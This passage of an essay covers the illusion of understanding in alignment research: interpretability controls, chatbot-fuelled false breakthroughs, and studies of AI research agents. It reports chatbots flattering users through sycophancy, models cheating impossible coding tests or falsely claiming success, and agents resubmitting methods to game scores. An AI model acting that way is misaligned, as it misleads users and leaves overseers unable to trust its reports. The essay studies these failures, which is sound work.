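The DeepMind team did find autoencoders useful for that purpose. One feature that separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so the team corrected the data. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks, so the comparison somewhat understates what the autoencoders contributed.

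Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought that the experiment tested the wrong claim. He argued that a classifier limited to a few human concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe, even if an autoencoder split a network's activity perfectly into such concepts. He preferred tests in which a person uses the meaning of the features. In one of his projects, researchers wanted a classifier to ignore gender but had no data that separated gender from what the classifier was meant to detect. They looked through the features, judged which ones concerned gender and switched them off.

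Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks said this made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems, but he still thought the argument for it was sound. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that if autoencoders were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them. The two sides agreed on most of the results but disagreed about which tasks would have been a fair test.

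### Comparing with random networks as a matter of routine

The salmon paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which needs a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with explicit alternatives. In one experiment, probes trained on the activity in BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer. But their results were not statistically distinguishable, at any layer, from those of probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

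A random network probably does this well because it keeps some information about which words a review contains, and words like "awful" give away the answer. The right comparison is therefore with random networks, not with guessing. Researchers can calculate how often a random network would match the real one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

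If 12 of 100 random networks match the real one, the p-value is 13/101, or about 13%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. If none of 20 random networks matches it, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%. So for many methods, 20 random copies are enough for a basic test, without training a new language model.

BERT did better on probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Its middle layers beat the random copies, although by much less than they beat a simple baseline. The test did not reject everything, so it showed which layers were worth studying further.

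The paper acknowledges that fitting a trained network better than random ones is still a weak test of an explanation. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and all of them may do better than they would on a random one. This can happen because a network has several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. If researchers disable one pathway, another may compensate, and they may wrongly conclude that the first did nothing.

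### What the failed controls do not refute

Failed controls have often led to better methods. After researchers found that probes could extract information from random networks, they limited how complex a probe could be and began removing information from networks to see whether their behaviour changed. Smith and colleagues welcomed a newer type of autoencoder, Matryoshka, which seemed to reduce a known fault in which a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. But Matryoshka was also one of the three types that recovered only 7% to 9% of the features in the artificial data, so even if it reduces that fault, it is not reliable in general.

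Some explanations also correctly predict what happens when researchers change the network. In the causal editing test, researchers replace some of the features active on the word "Paris" with those active on "Tokyo". If they have found the features for a city's country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. At the higher settings, fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 and those with directions fixed at random scored 0.57 to 0.62, so learning the directions helped. But the soft-frozen autoencoders did at least as well as the fully trained ones, reaching 0.78 at one setting, so a successful edit does not show that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

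How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to change a fact or clean up a dataset can use a rough tool that works. Marks said he had always treated autoencoders as a kind of sophisticated clustering. He thought researchers had more reason to be disappointed if they hoped to list everything in a network accurately enough to show it was safe.

### Theory without a network to randomise

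The salmon paper points out that interpretability is better placed than most sciences, because researchers can see the whole system, intervene on any part of it and construct comparison cases. People theorising about superhuman agents can do none of these things. The closest substitute is to apply a definition to something that obviously lacks the property. A definition of goal-directedness that includes a falling rock, for example, has something wrong with it. But this test only works where people agree that the property is absent. Everyone agrees that a network with random weights has learned nothing, but people disagree about whether a thermostat has a goal.

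The failures in interpretability are evidence that more data would not be enough to protect alignment theorists from the illusion of understanding. They do not show how often theorists are wrong, because they concern measurements rather than definitions. Interpretability researchers had complete access to their networks, and people still accepted saliency maps that an edge detector could imitate. Random-network controls were widely known after 2018, but in 2025 it was still news that a popular method had trouble with one. Some of this delay is reasonable, because researchers need time to develop a method before they test it thoroughly. But people who overestimate how well they understand a zipper seldom try to explain one until asked, and researchers may likewise find it easy to postpone a control when their explanations already look right.

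The 2023 control that autoencoders passed was the right check, but researchers ran it on a one-layer network, and the result did not hold for larger ones. This matters to alignment theorists because they rely heavily on small examples, having no large ones. A small example can refute a general claim, as Soares's did with Wentworth's claim about markets, but success in a small example is weaker evidence, because the idea may stop working at a size that nobody can yet test.

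## Reports of false breakthroughs made with AI assistants

In 2025 writers on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, described a new way to mistake the feeling of understanding for the real thing. People worked on an idea in long conversations with a chatbot and came to believe that they had made a scientific breakthrough when they had not. The pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, listed the signs. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) Some of these will probably be true of anyone in this position:

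- A chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough, either in a long conversation or with its memory of earlier conversations turned on.
- The idea often combines several fields, such as physics, AI and the study of consciousness, and the person has published no peer-reviewed work in the area.
- The write-up contains new terminology, along with words such as "recursive", "fractal", "emergent" and "coherence".
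- The chatbot has praised the person as well as the idea, or has told them that their doubts show the idea is valid.

The last sign resembles Nguyen's conspiracy theories, because it turns a reason for doubt into support.

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), an earlier post on the same forum, describes users who believe that they and a chatbot have found a new framework for AI alignment, "often involving evolution or recursion". It also describes users who believe that a chatbot's help and encouragement finally got them past the last obstacle in a hard problem they had thought about for ages. A researcher who had really resolved a confusion might describe the experience in the same words.

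One reader of eggsyntax's post recognised their own project in the list and felt "crushed and humiliated". They had already wondered whether the chatbot was misleading them, but thought it had only organised their reasoning. Half convinced that the warning applied to other people, they carried on. The experts they wrote to did not answer, so they decided to prepare a paper for peer review, because reviewers would have to evaluate it. They reported no verdict on the idea, which may have been good.

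People can make such mistakes without being flattered. Another reader once thought they had settled a famous open question in computer science by finding a fast way to solve a hard kind of logic problem. They had converted it into a different problem and marvelled at how easy that was to solve, but later realised that the two were not equivalent. Shimi's formal definition of goal-directedness failed in a similar way.

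Nobody knows how common these cases are. Eggsyntax wrote that far more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs, but gave no count, and made a "wild guess" that false breakthroughs had become about ten times as common because of chatbots. The evidence comes from people who later had doubts, worried relatives and posts that the forum rejected. These sources would not include people whom a chatbot helped reach a sound idea.

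The reports also provide little evidence about trained researchers. Eggsyntax expected most of the people affected to be from outside science. Some rejected posts contain errors such as adding a level of "meaningness" to the number of seconds since the Big Bang. An alignment theorist would notice that error, but might miss a subtly wrong definition that a chatbot agreed with.

### Why chatbots agree

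*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* attributes the behaviour to how developers train chatbots. They first train a model to predict text, which makes it very good at inferring things about a writer from small clues. Then they have people or other models rate its replies, and train it to produce highly rated ones. Developers can reward the correct answer to a sum or coding problem, but for open questions they mostly have to reward what people like, and people like agreement. The resulting tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

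Together, the two kinds of training could produce a chatbot that infers what a particular user hopes to hear and says it. The post suggests that if the user sounds like a serious researcher on the verge of a discovery, the chatbot will respond as the researcher's assistant might in a film about the discovery. One user quoted in the post realized only in hindsight that they had been "asking leading questions" and getting leading answers. This explanation is plausible, but the post presents it as a good guess and includes no measurements.

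Chatbots also write fluently and will discuss an idea for as long as the user wants, and both readable text and discussion can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

A private vocabulary can form within one conversation. Suppose a user and a chatbot coin the term "resonance depth" for how well an AI system's goals match its user's. The chatbot will then use the term consistently, because the earlier conversation is part of its input. It can immediately define resonance depth, apply it to new cases and relate it to other terms. According to Nguyen, this sort of ease produces a sense of clarity. In a research group, a new term has to make sense to several people, some of whom will object, but here only the user has to accept it. Nobody seems to have tested whether such terms make people more confident, but the experiments on "Depathapy" suggest that they would.

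Published measurements show that AI systems' reports of their own success are unreliable when a task is hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite evaluations in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks, so any claim of success had to be false. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The impossible task serves as a control, like a network with random weights. These figures do not measure agreement with a user's theory or how many users believed the false claims.

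### The checks proposed on LessWrong

Eggsyntax proposed three steps for anyone who thinks they have made a breakthrough. The first is to give a written account of it to a leading model with no memory of the earlier conversations and ask whether the work is valid and novel, without revealing who wrote it. Eggsyntax advises people to decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it, and not to take any criticism back to the original chatbot, which will probably persuade them to dismiss it. The second step is to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, record its predictions publicly and run an experiment that could refute it. The third is to write up the work as briefly as possible and ask other people for feedback.

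A review helps only if the reviewer is more likely to approve a right idea than a wrong one. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* warns that telling a chatbot to be "brutally honest" does not achieve this, since a critic who attacks everything is no more use than one who praises everything. The earlier invented example shows why. Of 1,000 ideas, 360 "clicked", and 90 of those were right. Suppose a chatbot now reviews the 360:

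| How the chatbot reviews | Right ideas praised | Wrong ideas praised | Share of praised ideas that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises 90% of all ideas | 81 | 243 | 25% |
| Told to be harsh, praises 10% of all ideas | 9 | 27 | 25% |
| Praises 80% of right ideas and 30% of wrong ones | 72 | 81 | 47% |
| The same, but the user asks up to five times until it praises the idea | 90 | 225 | 29% |

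The last row assumes that the attempts are independent. Asking a fairly good reviewer again until the answer is favourable removes most of the review's value, which is a reason to decide in advance how much weight to give the first answer.

Readers tried the first step themselves. One submitted a draft essay, which they called "crank-flavored", arguing that ageing extends lifespan. On a fresh account, Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it. GPT-5 Thinking was somewhat more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's own opinion. Eggsyntax, who had also found Gemini too flattering, planned to stop recommending it. Another reader asked GPT-5 Pro to compare several well-known essays with about 200 kilobytes of chatbot-written text, and it ranked the chatbot text first. Given a different prompt, it identified the text as crank work. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The readers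 also tested only dubious texts, so their results can't show whether any model would have rated a good idea higher.

The second step drew the strongest objection. The commenter Charlie Steiner pointed out that much good science, including observational studies and attempts to explain existing results, does not start from a quantitative hypothesis. He would instead ask whether the person knows the current state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. Eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would treat any exception as applying to them. Most conceptual work on alignment would fail the second step whether or not it was any good, so the step is a poor filter for alignment theory.

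LessWrong turns away work that relies heavily on LLMs. It labels some rejected posts as likely to be in an "LLM sycophancy trap". *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* argues that a paper written with a chatbot reads the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless, and that readers who have gone through dozens of worthless ones stop reading when they recognise the style. The post advises people to write without any help and see whether a version of a few sentences interests anyone. LessWrong's policy saves readers time, but it will exclude some good ideas. Eggsyntax thought an LLM's involvement was not in itself a reason to dismiss an idea.

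### Messeri and Crockett's argument about science

Experts who use AI tools competently may still overestimate what they understand. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, Nature, 2024) identifies four roles that scientists hope AI will fill, which the two researchers also discussed in an interview with Scientific American. An "Oracle" summarises existing research or proposes hypotheses, a "Surrogate" stands in for human subjects, a "Quant" analyses large amounts of data, and an "Arbiter" helps to evaluate research. All four appeal to scientists because they promise to overcome human limits. Messeri and Crockett worry that scientists will end up "producing more while understanding less".

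They describe three illusions, which *AI as a catalyst for transforming scientific research* reproduces in a figure:

- **Explanatory depth.** Scientists who use AI to model something overestimate how well they themselves understand it.
- **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists believe that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
- **Objectivity.** Scientists believe that AI has no point of view, or represents all points of view, although it carries those of its training data and its developers.

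The first extends Rozenblit and Keil's finding from zippers to scientific models. The paper is an argument about what could happen and includes no measurements of how well scientists who use AI understand their subjects.

AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that De Vaan and his colleagues found more diverse citations, including more books, in papers written with LLMs than in others. De Vaan took this to mean that scientists are searching more broadly. That counts against a simple version of the worry about the second illusion, but his team could not check whether the citations were appropriate, and AI search tools sometimes invent sources or misreport them. Scientists can also cite more widely while testing the same few kinds of hypothesis.

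### AI researchers on problems with a score

If chatbots can mislead people about their own ideas, it matters whether people can judge alignment research that AI systems produce. That seems to depend on how they judge it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study carried out with Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose problems that existing tests could score, covering ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks.

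In each experiment, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model, tried them and shared the results for up to 48 hours. A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, raising a model from 40% to 70% closed half of the gap to 100% and scored 0.5. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every test to score above zero. They rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

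The leading methods beat the untrained models on all ten problems in a further test that the agents had never seen. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The comparison favours the agents because people could not test or revise the ideas they submitted. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct contest. The result does show that agents can find useful methods when there is a reliable score to improve.

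The researchers confirmed that agents cheated to try to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A person who keeps asking chatbots until one approves is doing the same thing.

In two comparisons on a small model, the full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy tests. The tests measure whether a model gives up a true answer when the user believes a false one, which is a simpler behaviour than flattering a theorist. Testers need to know the true answer, and nobody knows it for a new theory of agency.

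These experiments also bear on Messeri and Crockett's worry about breadth. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, which was already prominent in the literature. But a model rated the novelty of the agents' winning method at 39 and the human ideas at 36, so the agents were not obviously more conventional than people. When the researchers accepted only methods rated as novel, the winning method scored 64. In open-ended audits of the retrained models' behaviour, this more novel method did better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy.

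### AI researchers on open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also used Claude Opus 4.8, but gave it questions with no score to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors judged the agents' work. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further money for experiments and full web access.

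The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with only logistical help. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. The agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them within hours and presented the failure as a finding. One agent tried several signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called "a huge leap".

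A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, reviewed it as a referee would. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not question the design. One outside AI tool recommended acceptance for early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents had dropped more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, but they were poor at judging what would count as an answer.

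The AI reviews fit eggsyntax's advice to consult a model that has not taken part in the conversation. But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one or was the harsh critic in the table.

The study has other limits. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same faults. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some.

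The same model therefore did well in one study and badly in the other, but the standards also differed. Chen's agents had to beat untested ideas that people had developed in a day, while those in the other study had to match papers that had taken months. An agent whose work is scored also learns within an hour or so that an approach has failed, whereas the agents with open questions had to work this out for themselves.

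### Judging conceptual research

Neither study tested conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, where argument is the only test. Carlsmith distinguishes it from "number-go-up" work, such as Chen's, and from "normal science", which is fuzzier but still involves experiments or checkable mathematics. The questions that Kirgis and colleagues set belong to normal science. It took experts who had spent months on those questions to give a detailed judgement, and there may be no such experts for a new definition of agency.

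People usually judge research partly by who produced it and how. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's detailed, consistent alibi partly because Bob could not have invented a story that good. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, readers have long taken a well-organised essay as a sign that its author thought carefully, but a chatbot can write one about anything. Readers can also often assume that a human colleague is trying to get things right, which is harder to know about an AI system.

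Bowkis and colleagues add that the mistakes in AI-produced research will tend to be those that reviewers miss, because developers train models to produce work that people approve. Suppose that 100 essays each contain one mistake, obvious in 80 cases and subtle in 20, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones. The essays they approve contain 8 obvious mistakes and 18 subtle ones, so the share that are subtle has risen from a fifth to more than two-thirds. A model trained on these approvals learns to avoid the obvious mistakes but learns much less about avoiding the subtle ones. Human authors learn from reviewers too, so AI systems differ only in degree here. AI systems may also make kinds of mistakes that people don't, which reviewers have no practice in spotting.

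Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic. He already finds AI systems useful for thinking through conceptual questions, and he thinks philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which answers are true. He also thinks researchers can test ways of evaluating conceptual work. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether those people do better with help from AI systems that debate the argument or break it into smaller steps. This would give a success rate for a kind of judgement that doesn't have one now. But experimenters can plant only mistakes they understand, so the rate may not hold for mistakes nobody has identified.

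## Checks that can show whether an idea has been understood

Experimenters can measure how well people judge ideas in general by planting mistakes in arguments. A theorist usually wants to know whether they understand one particular idea or only feel that they do. Researchers have proposed several checks for this. Most of the advice is based on experience, with few experiments to support it, and people can pass all of the checks without understanding the idea.

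One idea can illustrate all the checks: a system is an optimiser if it pushes the world towards a small set of states. A state is one complete arrangement of whatever the system can affect. *Optimization*, by Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, describes optimisation in almost the same words, and adds that researchers do not agree on what it is, either formally or intuitively. Soares admitted in MIRI's 2018 update that, if pressed to explain "optimization", he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense.

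### Writing out the mechanism

The simplest check is to write down, step by step, how a system produces its result. A chess program, for example, lists its legal moves, works out the likely replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move that scores best. A ball rolls into a valley because gravity pulls it downhill, and it stops at the bottom because friction uses up its energy. A bottle cap keeps water in because it is rigid and covers the opening.

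Writing these out shows that it is hard to say what "pushes" means. Only the chess program compares options. A force moves the ball, and the cap doesn't move anything. The check catches people who know what a thing does but only think they know how it works.

The written steps of an explanation are a better check of understanding than any loss of confidence from writing them, because that loss also extends to things people have not tried to explain.

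Someone asked to explain a mechanism step by step can still write steps that are too abstract to be wrong. "The program represents its goal, forms a plan and carries it out" sounds like a mechanism, but it would describe a person with a plan equally well. It helps to require that each step name a part that someone could remove with a predictable effect. If you remove the scoring from a chess program, it has no basis for preferring one legal move to another. To test "represents its goal" in the same way, someone would first have to find out where in the program that happens.

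### Trying at least three unlike uses

In a comment on Shimi's essay about formalisation, Wentworth wrote that he did not generally expect to clarify a concept properly with fewer than three use-cases. He compared this to finding a point on a map by triangulation. Two bearings nearly always cross somewhere, even if one is wrong, but a third will then usually miss the crossing point and reveal the error. If the landmarks are close together, the bearings are nearly parallel and don't locate the point precisely. Wentworth therefore looks for cases that feel as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon. He works on them one at a time, because each makes different requirements easy to see, and then tries to apply what he has learned to the others.

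A use-case is a purpose for which somebody needs the concept. Here are three for "optimiser":

- A biologist wants to measure how far selective breeding has moved a population of wheat from where chance would have left it.
- An engineer wants to know whether a robot will get round obstacles, including people who try to switch it off.
- An auditor has a program's code and wants to know whether it is an optimiser before anyone runs it.

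The definition helps the biologist, who can ask how rare the present population is among all the possible ones. It helps the engineer less, because it does not mention obstacles. It doesn't help the auditor, because it concerns what a system does to the world, and the auditor wants to assess the system before it has done anything. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem, pointing out that one purpose of defining optimisation is to avoid running dangerous optimisers. He therefore wanted a definition based on the algorithm's internal steps, but when he later reviewed his essay, he knew of none.

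This check catches definitions that fit only the example their author had in mind, as Shimi's definition of goal-directedness did. Testing on a second collection of text exposed the illusion about BERT's neurons in much the same way. But using three cases is only Wentworth's rule of thumb, and people can satisfy it by choosing cases that are alike in a way they have not noticed. They can also let a word's meaning change between cases, so that "small" means one state in a trillion for the wheat and one in two for the robot.

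### Builder and breaker

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski describes a game that he took from the ELK research report. The Builder makes a proposal and the Breaker looks for counterexamples. The Builder should state every assumption, use as few as possible and keep each one plausible. The Breaker can show that an assumption is implausible, or find a case where all the assumptions hold but the proposal still fails. The Builder then repairs the proposal or adds an assumption that excludes the case. Demski regards the players as partners, with the Breaker keeping them from accepting a bad idea and the Builder keeping them from throwing away a good one.

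A game about optimisers might go as follows, using points that researchers have actually made:

1. **Builder:** An optimiser pushes the world towards a small set of states. **Breaker:** A cap keeps the water in a bottle, and the water could be in vastly more places outside the bottle than inside. But a cap is just a rigid object.
2. **Builder:** Then a system optimises for a goal if the world meets that goal better than it would if the system were missing or scrambled. **Breaker:** The cap still passes, because without it the water would evaporate or spill. My liver also passes as an optimiser of my bank balance, because I couldn't earn anything without it.
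3. **Builder:** Then an optimiser has to move from many possible starting states to a smaller set of target states, and still get there if something disturbs it on the way. **Breaker:** That excludes the cap, which will not bring back a drop that I put outside the bottle. But if I push a ball back up the side of a valley, it rolls down again, so the ball is an optimiser.

Demski came up with the bottle cap example in a conversation with Filan, who published it along with the liver example. The Builder's last definition is roughly what Alex Flint proposed in a 2020 essay. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree and accepts that the ball is a weak optimising system. A barrier on the slope would stop the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over, so the valley, ball and robot together make a stronger optimising system.

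Filan later described an optimiser that the Builder's second definition misses, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The idea comes from thought experiments in which a person seems responsible for an act although a hidden device would have forced them to do it anyway. In Filan's example, he is playing Go and trying hard to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts playing badly. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so by this definition he is not optimising for a win, although he plainly is. One commenter objected that if Filan really wanted his side to win by any means, failing to let Shin play was a mistake. The counterexample therefore depends on exactly what his goal is.

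*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that Flint's definition leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. Its own test for an agent is whether the system would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. If the rules of chess changed so that the player who is checkmated wins, a program given the new rules would choose different moves. A ball rolling downhill fails the test because it would roll the same way whatever the consequences.

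| Proposed test | Chess program | Ball in a valley | Bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the world towards a small set of states | Yes | Yes | Yes, if holding water in place counts as pushing |
| Meets the goal better than if it were missing or scrambled | Yes, unless a stronger player would take over | Unclear, since without the ball nothing can reach the bottom | Yes |
| Reaches the target from many starting states, even when disturbed | Yes, against opponents it can beat | Yes, weakly | No |
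| Would act differently if its actions had different effects | Yes, if it has the new rules | No | No |

The third test is better for a definition meant to cover trees and wheat, and the fourth is better for identifying agents. Anyone who thought "optimiser" already had one clear meaning would see the table as a list of contradictions.

Counterexamples have worked well in alignment theory, where critics have exposed several errors in published work by building small cases. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), the pseudonymous researcher tsvibt tells newcomers to play builder/breaker five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) tsvibt advises them to break about five proposals, then devise one or two of their own and break those too. The advice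 is based on about a decade of personal experience, and tsvibt says it comes without evidence or justification.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that players treat speculative dangers as established. Each new danger rules out more options, so players end up exploring a small, contorted set of proposals and ignoring the simplest ones. He would rather ask under what conditions a danger is real and run an experiment to find out. Demski replied that the Builder can do that as a move in the game, and Turner agreed that he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, not its ideal form. But Demski also admitted that he is biased against such experiments because he doubts that results from present systems will carry over to much more capable ones, so Turner's worry seems reasonable in practice.

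A Builder can get through the game without understanding much by adding an exception for every counterexample. "An optimiser pushes the world towards a small set of states, unless it is a cap or a liver" avoids both objections but doesn't help anyone classify a new object. Breakers can also memorise counterexamples. Demski gives the example of wireheading, in which an AI system tampers with its own reward signal. When researchers ask "What if it wireheads?", they mean that nothing in the training rules this out, but readers often think they are predicting that it will happen.

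### Saying it without the special terms

The next check is to restate the idea without "optimiser", "pushes", "small" or "states". The result might be: "If you start it off in any of many arrangements, it ends up in one of a few, and it still does so if you interfere a little." People who do this have to decide what "small" is compared with. One reader of Flint's essay asked whether a system would count if its target set left out only a single possible state. Dovetail suggests measuring optimisation in bits, which gives an answer. If all the starting states are equally likely, the formula is:

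bits = log₂(number of starting states / number of target states)

A system that narrows 1,024 possible states to one has done 10 bits of optimisation. One that narrows them to 1,023 has also optimised, but only by about 0.0014 bits.

The plain version also makes it easier to recognise an idea that already exists under another name. A critic of Flint's essay pointed out that mathematicians who study changing systems already have the concept of an attractor, a set of states that a system tends towards from many starting points. Flint had acknowledged the connection. The critic also thought the words about disturbance were unnecessary, because disturbing a system just gives it a new starting state, and the definition already covers every starting state in the range. The critic's larger complaint was that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent reach its goal without knowing in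 advance what sort of world it is in. Without that condition, the critic argued, pandemics and runaway global warming also count as optimisers, although they call for very different precautions from AI.

People can pass this check without understanding the idea by swapping one special term for another. Replacing "pushes" with "steers" and "set" with "region" gives a new sentence with the same gaps. Plain words can also bring back the original confusion. Dovetail distinguishes agents from a ball rolling into a valley by saying that agents are "trying" to make changes, a familiar word that becomes unclear when applied to a chess program.

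### Giving it to an outsider

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, has published a procedure for testing the criteria in a definition. Several people apply the criteria to the same case and compare their verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the people understood the criteria differently, and the criteria may need changing. The more cases they agree on, the more likely they are to share an understanding of the criteria.

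Flint's essay has many cases that can be used to check whether his definition of an optimising system has been understood. He counts a growing tree as one because it keeps growing towards its full size after somebody cuts off a branch. He excludes a satellite because a push moves it into a different orbit and it does not tend to return. He also excludes moving billiard balls because shifting one changes where they all come to rest. But one reader argued that the billiard table qualifies, apparently because balls that keep moving will tend to end up in the pockets. The reader was applying Flint's own definition, so Flint's verdict must have depended on something he had not written down, perhaps that friction stops the balls first.

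In a harder version, the outsider reconstructs the definition without looking at the essay, then applies it to a system the author never discussed. This catches ideas that work only when their author is there to interpret them.

An author who answers each of an outsider's wrong verdicts with "that isn't quite what I meant" is applying the idea for the outsider. Outsiders who agree with each other may also share a mistake, as the astronomers who used Ptolemy's system did.

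### Predicting a result in advance

One way to check whether someone understands an idea is to have them use it to make a prediction and write it down before seeing the result, which guards against hindsight bias. The prediction has to be one they would not have made without the idea. For example, anybody can predict that a ball will roll downhill without thinking of it as an optimiser.

Flint gives a better example, a short program that finds the square root of 2 by starting with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce (x² − 2)². Overwriting most variables in most running programs causes a crash or a wrong answer. Flint predicted that his program would recover if x were overwritten, because it is an optimising system, and claimed that it would do so for any number the computer can represent.

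The claim is easy to check with his settings, by working out what the program does next:

| Number that replaces the guess | Where the program ends up |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.414, the right answer |
| −1 | −1.414, the other number whose square is 2 |
| 0 | 0, because the program finds no slope to follow and stops |
| 100 | Larger and larger numbers, until the program fails |

With −1, for example, the slope is 4 × (−1) × (1 − 2) = 4. The program subtracts a thousandth of this and gets −1.004, which is further from the right answer. The program recovers from any positive number up to about 15, so the idea predicts something surprising and true. But it works for a much narrower range of numbers than its author thought, and someone who tried only 3 would not have discovered this.

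A correct prediction can still come from a poor idea. The person may have been lucky, the prediction may have been too vague to fail, or a rival idea may predict the same thing. Interpretability researchers compare explanations with random networks for a similar reason. Testing a prediction also requires something to observe, and theorists who write about superhuman systems have no such systems to observe.

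### Practising on puzzles with known answers

Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, tests how well people judge their own ideas. He uses the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which players normally learn by moving things around. In his exercise, they must write a complete solution and say how likely each step is to work before they touch anything.

Three junior alignment researchers, working separately, each decided that a level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true. They were wrong, so each found another doubtful assumption, gave it about 70% and was wrong again. After three rounds each, all nine predictions had failed, though one researcher had eventually come down to 60%. If these estimates had been accurate and the predictions independent, nine failures would happen less than once in 10,000 tries. The researchers'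 estimates seem to have reflected how much they needed each assumption to be true.

A later group, which included more experienced people, did better. One person solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low chance of success. A third estimated about 50% on each of three attempts. This person expected surprises, but the errors still came from directions they had not considered.

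Arnold had a similar experience with a physics problem. He tried every approach he thought of, made models and estimates, and checked for anything he had missed. The work "felt very productive and reasonable", but his answer was wrong. His study partner, who relied more on thought experiments, got it right. Arnold concluded that he had felt he was making progress without making the kind that mattered.

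These are informal reports of a few sessions, and Arnold selected hard problems. He also thinks the skill may not transfer, so someone who learns to judge their own ideas about *Baba Is You* may still judge their ideas about AI poorly. He became good at judging his confidence in a training game within a couple of hours, but this helped him much less with questions he cared about.

Practice problems could be closer to AI alignment. Suppose someone writes 20 small game-playing programs, ten that compare possible moves and ten that follow a fixed list. A theorist watches them play, uses a definition to sort them into the two kinds, and says how sure they are of each verdict. The theorist then reads the code to check. If they were 90% sure on average but right about only 12 of the 20, the definition or their grasp of it needs work.

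### The case for leaving early ideas alone

All these checks favour ideas that their authors can already state clearly. In MIRI's 2018 update, Soares argued that the history of science is full of people who had mostly correct intuitions long before anybody made them precise. He mentions Faraday, and also Archimedes, who did useful work in both branches of calculus about two thousand years before people could readily teach it. A referee who demanded definitions might have rejected the work of both men.

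Leibniz and Newton based calculus on infinitesimals, nonzero quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number, but had no rigorous account of what these were. Wentworth argues that infinitesimals nonetheless matched people's intuitive ideas better than the rigorous definitions that replaced them. Whether a formula captures an idea is a separate question from whether mathematicians can prove things about the formula, and one can be true before the other is.

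These examples support protecting vague ideas less than they seem to. Faraday's experiments worked, and Archimedes got correct areas and volumes, so both men could have met a demand for results, though not one for formal definitions. They are also famous because they were right, and few people remember the vague intuitions that came to nothing.

Still, early checks can be costly. Take the earlier invented example of 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right. Suppose that a strict check on new ideas passes only 30% of the right ones, because most are still vague, and 10% of the wrong ones. After six months of work on an idea, the same check passes 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Researchers could check only at the end, or both at the start and at the end:

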